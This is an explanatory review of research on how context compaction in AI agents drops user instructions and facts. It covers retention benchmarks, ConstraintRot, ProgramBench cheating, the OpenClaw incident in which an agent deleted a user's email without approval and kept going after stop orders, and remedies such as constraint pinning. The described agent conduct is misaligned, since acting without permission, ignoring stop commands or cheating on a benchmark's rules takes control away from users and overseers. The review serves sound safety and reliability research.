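Zahn and Chana measured how much information compaction loses and whether a separate store avoids the loss. In one test, they had Claude compress 2,000 drug facts, about 111,000 characters, into a summary of about 3,000 characters, then asked it about 20 of the facts. Claude answered 40% correctly and said it no longer had the information for the other 60%.

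The 60% figure comes from one compaction and one set of questions, and there are reasons to doubt it. A summary of that length has room for about 54 facts at their original length, less than 3% of the total, so 40% is surprisingly high. In another test in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered no questions correctly after only tenfold compression, compared with nearly 37-fold here. The loss was clearly severe, but these results don't show how large it was.

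Their test of repeated compaction used 20 deliberately unusual project constraints, each mentioned once in a conversation of 88 turns. One was that the client had vetoed Redis, a popular data store, and another was that the program should retry a failed request seven times rather than the usual three. After one round of compaction, the model retained 91% of the constraints. After two rounds it retained 62%, and after three it retained 46%, averaged over five runs of the test. Total compression also rose, from 9-fold to 31-fold, so the test can't separate the effect of repeated compaction from that of heavier compression. A model that lost a constraint tended to revert to the common default, and nothing in its output showed that the constraint was missing.

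As an alternative, Zahn and Chana propose storing each fact as a separate entry under an exact key made from its subject and the property it describes. This method scored 100% in both tests. But a lookup works only if the fact has been stored and the question leads to the same key. When Zahn and Chana phrased their questions in less standard ways, accuracy fell to 80%.

In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent read a long document in chunks and had to remember twelve facts. It recalled about 95% of them when it could retrieve what it had dropped, but only 33 to 56% when each summary overwrote the last. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that after three cycles of compaction, a model retained 62% of its factual knowledge but only 36.3% of the corrections to how it should do things.

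Saha ran a much longer test, with 108 forced compactions of an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5. He gave the agent ten facts once, in a file that he then deleted. The facts disappeared at the first summary and were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries. By the final phase, the agent was searching the scaffold's session files for them, contrary to its instructions. A saved transcript can evidently help an agent that knows what it has lost. In a parallel run, Saha's software reinserted the same facts after each of 138 compactions, and they arrived intact every time.

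These comparisons favour a separate store, but they leave out most of the ways memory can fail. Zahn and Chana, like *What to Keep, What to Forget*, tested direct requests for the stored information. The memory systems in the macaron study also did well on such requests. Saha's software delivered the facts to the agent, so it didn't have to look for them.

### Errors that carry into later tasks

A store preserves mistakes as well as facts, and an attacker can tamper with it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an error spreads in AgentDriver, an agent that plans a vehicle's path. The agent retrieves a flawed plan as an example, produces another flawed plan from it, and stores that one too. When the researchers stored the correct path instead of the agent's own attempt, performance improved immediately.

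The risk may be greater when agents store general lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent infers a faulty rule, follows it on a later task, and infers the same rule again from the record of that task. Deleting the original rule doesn't break the cycle, because the record of the actions it led to is still in the store.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task type, agents that stored both records of past tasks and rules inferred from them did worse than agents that stored only the records. ExpeL, an existing system that stores rules, solved 7.2% of the household tasks with Llama 4 Scout, compared with 29.3% for an agent with no memory between tasks.

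The paper's title overstates the general result, though, since most forms of memory did better than no memory. The evidence for the cycle is also indirect. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules, which they call "consistent with" errors reproducing themselves. Their method keeps the records, works out new guidance for each task and discards that guidance afterwards. It scored highest in seven of the nine combinations, but an error can still spread through the records it keeps.

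Correcting the memory store seems to help. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates the effect of an error stored in memory from its effect on later questions and feedback in the conversation. Memory usually accounted for more of the lasting damage, and repairing it worked better than repairing the conversation alone. Repairing both removed almost all of the remaining error.

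## Which instructions survive compaction

External memory protects an instruction only if someone saved it there. Users type most of their instructions into the chat and don't save them elsewhere, so once the scaffold compacts the history, those instructions survive only if the summary includes them.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often summaries keep side constraints. They define a side constraint as an instruction that limits how the agent does the task and stays in force in later turns until the user changes or withdraws it or its scope ends. In one example, a user asks the agent to email Sarah to say the user will be late, and adds "show me the draft before sending anything from now on". The goal of telling Sarah would be the same without this constraint, but the agent could send the email without the user seeing it first.

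The researchers sort side constraints into five types by what they limit:

- actions, such as drafting emails but never sending them
- information, such as never writing the user's phone number into a file
- process, such as searching the web before every answer
- preference between equally good answers, such as metric over imperial units
- output, such as replying only in bullet points

An agent that forgets the bullet points does little harm, so an average over all five types mixes serious losses with trivial ones.

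Retention is the share of side constraints that the context still states after compaction. Wang and colleagues measured it by giving GPT-5.4 each constraint and the compacted text and asking, yes or no, whether the text still stated the constraint. A paraphrase counted as retained, but a vaguely similar theme didn't. A person who labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with it on all 50, and a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreed on 98.5% of nearly 2,000.

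A model can break a rule that is still in its context. The researchers also gave a model, gpt-oss-120b, a choice between two responses, one of which broke the constraint. When the context held the full history, with the constraint near the beginning, the model chose the permitted response 59 to 71% of the time, depending on the kind of history. Without the constraint, it did so 46 to 51% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing, so a model can also comply by chance with a rule it has lost. When the constraint came directly before the question, the model chose the permitted response at least 93% of the time. In the researchers' email inbox experiment, some agents deleted messages without permission even after the user had restated the rule.

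### Continuing and continuing correctly

Salle and colleagues suggest why rules might be lost first. A model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and it may be able to continue without a rule that it needs to do the task correctly. In the database migration, the agent can't continue without knowing which tables it has moved and which script failed. But it can continue without "don't touch the billing tables", and no command will return an error because the rule is missing. Chen (2026) gives much the same explanation in *Governance Decay*.

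The default summary prompts fit this account. Anthropic states in one of its prompts that the summary is meant "to provide continuity" so that the model can make progress. But the account is still a hypothesis. Summarisers may instead leave out rules simply because the prompt, like this one, doesn't request them.

That can't be the whole explanation, because rules also disappeared from summaries written with the OpenCode prompt, which explicitly calls for them. The prompt in OpenAI's Codex, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), also calls for "constraints, or user preferences", but none of these studies measured how well Codex's summaries keep them. Salle and colleagues also suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it.

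### Fifteen instructions in long histories

Wang and colleagues built a test suite called CONPACT around 15 constraints, three of each type. They added one constraint at a time to the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens, compacted the history once, and checked whether the constraint was still there. They used 50 histories of each kind, so each summariser was tested 750 times per kind of history.

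The histories came from three public collections: ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, runs of a tool-using agent, and long web-research runs. Few chats are close to 100,000 tokens long, so the researchers joined an average of 128 conversations on similar topics to make each chat history. Each tool-use history combined about seven runs, and each research history was a single run.

The summarisers were mostly open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used either Anthropic's prompt or the one from Pi, a scaffold component that the OpenClaw agent uses. The Pi prompt has seven fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences. Two other methods wrote no summary. One kept the last five turns, and the other, LLMLingua-2, deleted words until about 500 tokens remained. The table gives retention for each. Its last column covers constraints already present in real coding runs.

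| Method and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat | Natural, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% | 21.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% | not tested |
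| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% | not tested |

The paper's headline figure, an average retention of 17%, is the mean of the 24 results in the first three columns. It is of little use to an operator who runs a recent commercial model, because retention varied widely between methods and models. The two methods that write no summary kept almost nothing, as expected when the constraint is in the first message. The open-weight summarisers averaged 9%. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50% despite longer histories of 220,000 tokens, though it had only 300 attempts per kind.

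GPT-5.4-mini's results range from 6.7% to 98% with the same prompt. The number of user messages may partly explain this range. A 100,000-token research history has one user message, while a chat history of that length has about 257, most of which make a new request. Even a careful human reader might think the user had finished with a constraint from the first of 128 unrelated conversations. But the number of user messages can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept more constraints in the tool-use histories, which have about nine user messages, than in the research histories.

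Compaction preserves more constraints when the prompt asks for them. When the researchers added an instruction to Anthropic's prompt to preserve every lasting constraint from the user, retention in the chat histories rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3, though most of the constraints were still lost. Anthropic tells developers to write their own prompt when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs, but a developer has to notice the loss first.

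Constraints pasted into other people's conversations may not reflect how agents are really used, so Wang and colleagues also tested 126 natural constraints. They collected these from GitHub issues (bug reports or requests for changes to a program) and paired each with the run in which an agent had worked on that issue. One issue included the instruction to "just ignore the runtime errors about being unable to send the tracing information". No method kept more than 28.6% of the natural constraints. Most methods still did better than on the pasted ones, partly because some agents restated the constraint as they worked, which repeated it closer to the end of the run.

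The only user message in these runs was the issue itself. A scaffold that preserves the opening message, as Inspect does, would have kept all of these constraints regardless of what the summariser wrote.

### Length, position, wording and type

Retention falls steeply as the history grows. In the tool-use histories, the best summariser's retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. The summaries hardly got longer. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens for the short tool-use histories and 631 for the long ones, so summaries of nearly the same length had to cover ten times as much material.

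Compacting early may not preserve the constraint any better over a long task. The researchers measured one compaction at a time, but an agent that compacts every 10,000 tokens does so ten times as often as one that compacts every 100,000. If each compaction had an independent 90% chance of keeping the constraint, the chance of it surviving all ten would be about 35%, which is no better than compacting once at 100,000 tokens.

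Position matters about as much as length. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on tool use, retention was 36% when the constraint was in the first user message, 57% in the middle one and 80% in the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the history. They tested this by halving the history to 50,000 tokens, which should shorten that distance most for constraints near the beginning. Retention rose by 23 points for those, by 13 for constraints in the middle and by 1 for those at the end. The main results all come from constraints in the first message, where retention was lowest but where a user is also likely to put a rule.

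Repeating a constraint helps up to a point. In the chat histories, retention rose quickly between one and ten repetitions and levelled off at around 30, far more than most people would repeat themselves.

Wording had a smaller effect. Starting the instruction with "This is an important constraint:" raised gpt-oss-120b's retention in the tool-use histories from 24% to 38% with the Pi prompt, and from 9% to 22% with Anthropic's. Saying that the constraint applied for the rest of the session raised retention nearly as much, and using both phrases added little. Qwen3's retention stayed below 3% regardless of wording.

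Of the five types, summarisers tended to keep preferences best and process constraints worst, but the order varied with the kind of history. Even the best result averaged over the three kinds was only 36%, for preferences under gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt, so a user can't protect a constraint just by recasting it as another type.

### Three rules in ProgramBench

Salle and colleagues studied rules that were part of the task, using newer models that summarized their own work. ProgramBench forbids the agent from copying the original program's code or binary, using the internet, or submitting anything that derives from or wraps the original. These three rules are in the first user message, which OpenCode doesn't preserve.

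Claude Sonnet 5 read every summary and counted how many of the three rules were missing. The average was 0.92 after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth, 2.41 by the fifteenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

The judge seems reliable. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing its verdicts, and the two agreed closely on all three rules. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge counted a rule as present and the human counted it as missing, so the true losses are probably a little higher than the judge's count suggests.

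The differences between models are larger than the differences between early and late compactions:

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

This makes the rising average hard to interpret. At the lowest threshold, Opus compacted only about five times per run, far less often than the two OpenAI models, so very few of the thirtieth compactions can have come from Opus. The average would rise as Opus dropped out even if no model's summaries got worse during a run. The average loss at the thirtieth compaction, 2.65, is close to GPT-5.3-Codex's average across all its compactions. Repeated summarising probably does add to the loss, since a lost rule can't be recovered, but the combined curve exaggerates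 how quickly this happens for any one model.

Each model summarised its own work, so the results don't show whether Opus would preserve the rules equally well when summarising GPT-5.4's work. The task also wasn't typical of how people give instructions, since the rules were an explicit part of the assignment and appeared once.

### Constraints in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues took instructions from actual users from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 recorded coding sessions. The sessions come from public projects whose developers chose to install a logging tool, and around 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. These developers are early adopters who don't mind strangers reading their sessions, and Baumann and colleagues warn that other users may behave differently.

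Salle's group sampled 44 sessions with at least one compaction. Claude Sonnet 5 read the conversation up to the compaction and listed the explicit constraints that still applied, 269 in total, quoting the user's words for each. The model then judged, from the next summary alone, whether an agent continuing from it would still know about each constraint.

The summaries kept 81%. What they lost was very uneven:

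- Feature requirements, which describe what to build, made up 96 of the 269. The summaries lost 6.2% of them.
- Process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, made up 39. The summaries lost 35.9%.
- Scope exclusions, which say what the agent must leave alone, had a loss rate of 36.8%.

"Don't touch the billing tables" is a scope exclusion. The continuity hypothesis predicts this pattern, because an agent can hardly build a feature without knowing what it is, but it can build one without knowing what to leave alone. Once the agent has written the code, much of the feature's specification is also visible in the files, whereas an instruction to leave something alone produces no file.

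A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was stricter and put the overall loss at 24.5%. Its ratings matched the first judge's on 89% of the constraints. Under both judges, process instructions and scope exclusions were lost much more often than feature requirements, but the judges differed on which of those two categories had the highest loss. Each category contains few constraints, and constraints from the same session share one summary, so a few poor summaries could shift these percentages noticeably. The gap between 6% and 36% is wide enough that at least its direction is probably correct.

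### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The two figures count different things. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints are feature requirements, which are part of the goal and so aren't side constraints in the sense used here. Scope exclusions and process instructions are closer to side constraints, and the summaries kept a little under two thirds of those. The gap between that rate and GPT-5.4-mini's 50% in CONPACT is much smaller than the gap between 81% and 17%.

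The judges also applied different standards. In CONPACT, the summary had to contain the constraint as a stated instruction, and the judge was instructed in its prompt to be strict. In the SWE-chat analysis, the summary only had to imply the constraint clearly. A note such as "user is reviewing each phase before the next one starts" might therefore pass in the SWE-chat analysis but fail in CONPACT.

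CONPACT's histories are also harder. The constraint appears only once, at the start, while the request for a summary comes at the end, and the agent that produced the rest of the history never saw the constraint. If the constraint is to write numbers as words, the next 100,000 tokens may be full of digits, and a summariser could reasonably treat the instruction as lapsed. Real users repeat their constraints. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent's work in half of all turns. In CONPACT, constraints were retained better when they were repeated or more recent.

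The remaining difference is in the summarisers. The 126 constraints from GitHub issues are the fairest comparison, because the agents did work under them and most are prohibitions. The open-weight models kept 21 to 29% of these, while the summaries in the Claude Code sessions kept 63% of scope exclusions. The looser judge explains some of that gap, and the better summariser probably explains more. Nobody has tested this by running the same summariser and judge on both sets.

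The SWE-chat figures are the better guide for someone using a current commercial coding agent. The relevant figure is the loss of about a third of side constraints at a single compaction, rather than the overall figure of 19%. The CONPACT figures are more useful for someone who has a small open-weight model summarise long histories to save money.

### A separate list of constraints

Rather than trying to improve the summary, Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, keep the constraints on a list of their own. It works as follows:

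1. After each user message, the small model receives that message, the assistant's previous reply and the current list. It uses the reply only to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward".
2. For each instruction in the message, it considers whether the instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later.
3. If the answer is clearly yes, it writes the constraint as one sentence, with a short quotation from the user as evidence. It discards uncertain cases and anything that concerns only the current task.
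4. The scaffold adds the new constraints to the list, leaving out duplicates.
5. At each compaction, the scaffold places the whole list after the summary.

The summariser never processes the list, so repeated compaction can't degrade it. The list contained 93.7% of the constraints in the tool-use histories, 95.1% in the research histories and 90.3% in the chats, where the best prompt had preserved 38%. Constraints on actions were included least often, at 88% on average. The share of permitted responses rose from about 54% to between 93 and 96%, probably partly because the list comes at the very end of the compacted context. The small model needed no extra training and took at most 13 seconds to process a 100,000-token history.

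The test was favourable, however. The small model has to decide whether an instruction applies for the rest of the session, and by default each constraint came with a phrase saying that it did. The researchers didn't try the list on the constraints from GitHub issues, which are worded less explicitly. They also don't report how often the model recorded something that wasn't a constraint. If it did so often, a long session could end with a list full of instructions the user never meant to last.

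The small model extracts constraints only from user messages, so it would miss a rule that the agent read in a file or received from a tool. It might also miss "don't touch the billing tables". That rule applies to one migration and would be irrelevant if the user next asked about the weather, so the test in step 2 could exclude it as an instruction for the current task. Scope exclusions, which fared worst in the real sessions, are often tied to a single task in this way.

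The list only grows, so if a user says "don't act until I tell you to" and later gives the go-ahead, the old instruction stays on the list and returns after every compaction. At best, the agent asks for permission it already has. A user who changes their mind twice could leave the agent with contradictory instructions and no indication of which is current. A workable version would need a way to remove entries, which would create a risk of removing the wrong one.

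The constraint list also doesn't remove anything from the summary, which can contain rules and permissions that nobody gave. Retention doesn't measure this opposite error. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for it in summaries by two small open-weight models. Between 1.2 and 2.4% of the summaries contained a restriction that the record didn't support, and between 0.1 and 1.3% contained an unsupported approval. These are minimum figures, because the judges read only summaries that a simpler program had flagged. In one case, a colleague approved a change and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary recorded only the approval. Chu also planted a false approval in the summary and added a correct statement of the permissions after it, much as the constraint list does. The correct statement only partly overrode the false approval.

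## When a lost instruction leads to a forbidden action

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had deleted email from her inbox without her permission. She had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". By early March the post had close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Yue blamed compaction, and her report led Wang and colleagues to run a controlled version of the task.

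### The evidence about Yue's inbox

Yue shared screenshots of her chat with the agent, which Willison (2026) describes. The agent was running commands that searched the inbox and moved messages to the trash. One command included a comment to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told the agent not to do that, then twice to stop, but the commands continued. Krebs on Security (2026) also describes screenshots of Yue ordering the agent to stop. She finally ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

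The screenshots are good evidence that the agent acted without approval and continued after she objected, but they don't show what was in its context at the time.

According to Yue, the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. That's plausible, given how often summaries drop rules of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* also points out that she had given the instruction only in the chat, not in OpenClaw's memory file, whose contents survive compaction.

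No published investigation confirms the explanation, though. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents compaction as what Yue "believes" happened. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her and lists one press report. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* is an AI-written summary that doesn't mention compaction.

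Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue told another user she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. A leftover instruction could have pushed the agent to act even with her rule still in its context. After the incident, she asked the agent whether it remembered the rule. It replied that it did and had violated it, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The reply is weak evidence of whether the summary had dropped the rule, because her question restated the rule and the agent only had to agree.

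Compaction also doesn't explain why Yue's messages had no effect, since by her account the rule was already lost when she sent them. The messages may not have reached the model while it was running commands. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but each message in Willison's description contains other words.

Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. TechBriefly (2026) and Verkkouutiset's *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa* report more than 200 emails. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports thousands, while the AI Incident Database states only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. In its reply, the agent mentioned "hundreds", some trashed and some archived. "Hundreds" is probably the safest figure, although a model can misreport what it did. Email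 services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so the permanent loss may have been much smaller.

### A controlled version of the inbox task

Wang and colleagues gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens). Most came from the Enron archive, a public collection of the energy company's email. The user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". Scripted replies told it to keep going but never approved a deletion. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it once, using the Pi prompt that OpenClaw also uses. The agent then continued from the summary and a short message such as "Continue."

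No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, 30 of the 100 sessions contained at least one unauthorised deletion. In one of them, the summary misstated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten of them.

The 100 sessions aren't independent, because the researchers ran the task up to compaction only 20 times and then continued from each summary five times, with a different phrase each time. The 0 out of 100 before compaction is therefore 0 out of 20, and a true rate as high as 14% could produce that result by chance. The 30 sessions with deletions could come from as few as seven summaries. The effect is probably real because it's so large, but 30% is a rough figure.

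The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%) and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). Comparing these rates is more informative than counting how many of the 30 sessions with deletions lacked the rule, because most summaries had dropped it anyway. The 25 sessions that kept the rule come from only five summaries.

To test whether the missing rule was responsible, the researchers repeated the 100 continuations with the rule restated in the first user message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The summary, the mailbox and the stage of the task were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the restated rule or from chance.

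It is less clear why 13 sessions still went wrong. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same response, and it eventually deleted eight emails. The summary may be part of the reason, because if it describes the task as deleting spam, a next message that says to wait does not change that description. Timing could also matter, because the agent was still reading the inbox before compaction and was closer to finishing afterwards, when it would be most likely to act on its suggestions. The experiment did not test an agent that reached that stage without compaction.

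Losing a rule often doesn't change what the agent does. The same researchers tested this with constraints from GitHub issues, asking a model to choose between a permitted response and a forbidden one. After compaction, it chose the permitted response 80 to 86% of the time, depending on the method, even though no method had kept more than 29% of the constraints. Restating the constraint just before the question raised this to 93 to 98%, a gain of 8 to 17 percentage points. The agents in these runs had worked under the constraint from the start, so the remaining history probably steered the model towards complying. Many of the constraints may also describe what a sensible programmer would do anyway.

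### Seven models and nine rules

Chen tested more models, using rules that the agent had a direct reason to break. In his benchmark, ConstraintRot, each session works as follows:

1. A message early in the history states a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company.
2. Routine work follows until the history is long enough to compact.
3. The scaffold compacts the history.
4. The user makes a request that breaks the rule if the agent simply does what it is asked, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer.
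5. The agent responds with one tool call, and a program checks whether the call would have the forbidden effect. The scaffold never carries out the call.

Chen ran seven models on nine tasks, three times each, under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions. The main comparison uses two of those conditions, with 189 sessions each. With the rule in the context and no compaction, no model broke it. After one compaction, models broke it in 30% of sessions. The table also shows how often each model took the forbidden action when it had been given no rule.

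| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Models took the forbidden action 30% of the time after compaction and 47% of the time when they had never received the rule, so compaction undid almost two thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek and Kimi took the action more often after compaction than when they had never received the rule. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending request look routine while leaving out the rule against it. That may explain the result, but each percentage for a single model comes from only 27 sessions. DeepSeek took the action in 16 sessions after compaction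 and in 10 without the rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a larger run with five of the models, the rise was 37 points, with a margin of error of about six, so the overall effect is well established within this benchmark.

Violations also depended heavily on whether the rule was still in the compacted context. There were no violations in the 90 sessions where a judge model found that it was, compared with a rate of 38% in the 315 sessions where it was missing. That rate is very close to the 37% in the inbox experiment, but this is probably a coincidence because the tasks are so different. The judging is less reliable than the count of violations. Chen had no human labels, and when he compared several judge models, pairs of them agreed on only 62 to 83% of the summaries.

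#### Company rules and safety norms

Five of the nine rules are ones a company might set, restricting who can receive email, the language of messages, where status reports go, the region for database changes, and spending above $100. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 33 to 67 points, with an average of 50. The other four are safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number and not switching off security logging. Violations of these rose by 6 points on average, and for two of the four they didn't rise at all.

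This is probably because models learn in training to refuse to do things like reveal a social security number, so they don't need the rule in their context. They don't learn in training which channel a particular company uses for its status reports. "Don't touch the billing tables" is also a company rule, since changing a billing table is ordinary database work unless someone has forbidden it. A developer who checked an agent only against widely shared safety norms would miss most of the problem.

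Training isn't complete protection either. After compaction, violations of the rule against deleting parts of a live database rose by 14 points.

#### Where the rule is and how hard the scaffold compresses

Chen also tested the five company rules on three models, delivering each rule through different channels. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the scaffold preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user instruction, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool result. The memory entry was text already in the history, so a scaffold that reloads its memory file from disk after compacting, as Claude Code does, should have fewer violations.

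Shorter summaries also led to more violations. When the length limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of cases in which the rule survived fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. DeepSeek's violation rate rose from 20% to 65% over the same range.

If the amount of compression matters more than the length of the summary, Chen's severe settings are closer to real use than they look. Nobody would have an agent continue from a 15-word summary, but Chen's histories were short too. The one length he reports is 5,900 tokens, which a 300-word summary compresses about 14-fold and a 15-word summary about 280-fold. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, summarisers compressed 100,000 tokens 182-fold on average.

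Violations rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds of it. The rate also varied by method. It was 38% when the scaffold kept only recent turns, 36% with summaries built in layers, 26% with an ordinary summary, and 0% with a method that also kept the oldest turn. That last result follows from the design, because the oldest turn contained the rule.

#### Existing agent frameworks

To see whether this happens outside his own scaffold, Chen tested several frameworks that developers use, running 20 sessions for each result. DeepSeek's violation rate was 65% in LangGraph, 95% with the summariser from a related library, LangMem, and 100% with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages. GLM-5.1 had no violations in the main test, where its summaries kept the rule, but with LangMem they stopped doing so reliably and its violation rate rose to 70%.

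Apart from the GLM result, these tests used DeepSeek, which had one of the two highest violation rates in the main test. The tests confirm that the failure can happen in real frameworks, but the percentages are too high to apply to other models. A 35% result with OpenAI's Agents SDK is even weaker evidence, because Chen supplied the compacted summary himself instead of using the SDK's own compaction.

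ConstraintRot has one author, and other researchers would need to replicate it before its exact figures deserved much weight. The summaries were deliberately tight and, more importantly, every session ends with a request for the action the rule forbids. The 30% estimates how often an agent breaks a rule when someone asks it to, after fairly harsh compaction. It doesn't measure how often that situation arises in ordinary work.

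### Rule-breaking that compaction doesn't explain

Salle and colleagues found a much weaker connection between compaction and forbidden actions in long runs where nobody asked the agent to break a rule. They used ProgramBench, which has three rules against cheating, and a judge model flagged the runs in which the agent cheated. They then found the first forbidden action in each log and checked whether it came before or after the first compaction.

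According to the paper's main text, cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules can't explain why it started. The appendix supports this for only one of the three models. The table shows when the first violation happened in the runs where a model broke a rule.

| Model | Runs that broke a rule | Before any compaction | Later, rule missing from the summary | Later, rule still there | Unclear |
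|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

In runs of about 1,400 steps, Opus usually broke a rule within the first 30 or so. The full instructions were still in its context then, so better summaries would not have prevented this.

The two OpenAI models show the opposite pattern, with 15 of their 21 violations following a summary that omitted the rule. This is weak evidence that compaction was the cause, because their summaries omitted most of the rules anyway. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 91% of them on average. If its violations had nothing to do with the summaries, about eight of its nine clear cases would still have followed a summary without the rule, but only six did. GPT-5.4 omitted 59% on average, and all nine of its later violations followed a summary without the rule, which is more than that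 average predicts. But the average covers three rules, which the model may not have omitted equally often.

A better test compares how often agents broke a rule after a summary dropped it with how often they broke it after a summary kept it. The researchers took 60 runs with no violation before the first compaction and checked each rule after each compaction, which gave 4,980 cases. Agents broke the rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of the 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%). All 26 violations were of the ban on using the internet.

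Agents broke the missing rules about twice as often, but this is weak evidence because the comparison group had only three violations. A rough calculation from the counts gives a plausible range from a 40% reduction in the violation rate to a sevenfold increase, so the data are consistent with compaction having a substantial effect or none.

In real coding sessions from SWE-chat, agents also violated user constraints more often when a summary had dropped them, though this result is equally uncertain. They violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). Half of the dropped constraints never came up again. The gap was widest for process instructions, where agents violated 4 of 7 dropped instructions and 3 of 19 kept ones, although one wide gap among several categories could be luck. Six dropped scope exclusions,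 such as "don't touch the billing tables", came up again, and agents violated none of them.

The researchers also rescored their runs, giving zero to any that broke a rule. The original scores stayed about the same however many times an agent had compacted its context. The new scores fell from 0.03 below the task average with no compactions to 0.28 below with 32 or more. But runs with many compactions are also longer, which gives an agent more opportunities to cheat.

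The conflict between these results and Chen's is smaller than it looks. In ConstraintRot, the user asks for the forbidden action straight after the compaction. In ProgramBench, an agent can go through dozens of compactions without needing the internet, in which case losing the rule has no effect. Most of the gap between 38% and 0.6% probably comes from how often the agent had a reason to take the forbidden action. The danger is greatest when the forbidden action is also the natural next step, as it was in Yue's inbox, where the task was to pick out emails to delete.

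### Pinning the rules in the context

Chen calls his remedy constraint pinning. The scaffold copies each rule into a separate store that it never compacts. After each compaction, it puts the rules back into the context word for word and checks that the new context contains them. Neither the model nor its tools need to change. The constraint list from Wang and colleagues works in much the same way and uses a small model to find the rules.

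With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in 189 sessions, which makes a true violation rate above about 1.6% unlikely under these conditions. The rules took up about 47 tokens, a tiny part of any history long enough to need compacting. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the store didn't weaken the effect.

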